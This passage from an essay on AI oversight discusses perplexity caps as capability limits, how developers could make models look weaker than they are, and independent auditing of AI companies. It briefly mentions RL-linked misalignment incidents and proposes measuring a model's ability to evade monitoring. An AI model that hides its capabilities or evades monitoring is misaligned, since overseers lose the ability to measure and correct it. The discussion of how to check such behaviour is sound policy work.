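| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit triggered by falling loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's internal capability index. This evidence against one company's metric therefore relies on another company's metric.

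In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by only about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap led companies to put more effort into the second stage.

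Kaplan raised that possibility too. He thinks reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of misalignment, and says there is evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the first stage could therefore push developers towards a more dangerous way of making progress.

Developers could also make a model look weaker than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never predicts the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing it but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also have honest reasons for some changes that distort the measure, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. An auditor would then have to judge the developer's purpose, as the TPC did with features built for its tests.

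Pachocki had already acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress after pretraining. Kaplan suggested also tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of what matters, but each would need its own definition and test protocol, and at least the first two would depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities.

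The exchange is good evidence that reporting can come before agreement on measurement. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after Pachocki's post. Companies rarely share such data, and Pachocki had said that publication would show competitors where OpenAI stood. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within each company matters most. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as a baseline that companies could improve later, provided that a reasonable third party rules on disputes, but Pachocki did not say who that third party would be.

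### Can outside evaluators provide the missing checks?

Many of these replies depend on someone outside the company who can keep a set of hidden questions, repeat elicitation or detect a manipulated loss figure. Companies are giving such people access, but that is only a first step. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful.

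Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible. METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic may go further than anything available then. Until the highest level is possible, an audit can find many mistakes and some false reporting, but it can't guarantee that a company has hidden nothing.

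Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose metrics and criteria themselves, since an auditor who only confirms a company's chosen figures doesn't correct a selection that flatters the company. But if each auditor chose differently, results would again be inconsistent, and companies would have a reason to hire whichever auditor used the most lenient method. To prevent this, they propose standard terms of engagement, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

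Problems with payment are harder to resolve. An auditor paid by the company it examines may worry about losing the next contract. Work meant to help everyone compare models can also depend on a developer's money. Google DeepMind, for example, funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This funding isn't evidence that the method is biased, but a reader who distrusts developers' figures might reasonably want to know about it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

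Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of these authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies and could gain work from more auditing. A common fund, paid for by developers, governments and donors, could stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. But if most of the money came from developers, auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, and might be reluctant to criticise a practice that all the companies shared, even if they were willing to criticise one company.

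Cotra suggests making evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. METR tried this in its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its report included an appendix on methods, which let other researchers question its reasoning, but they could not rerun the analysis because METR did not share its prompts or code.
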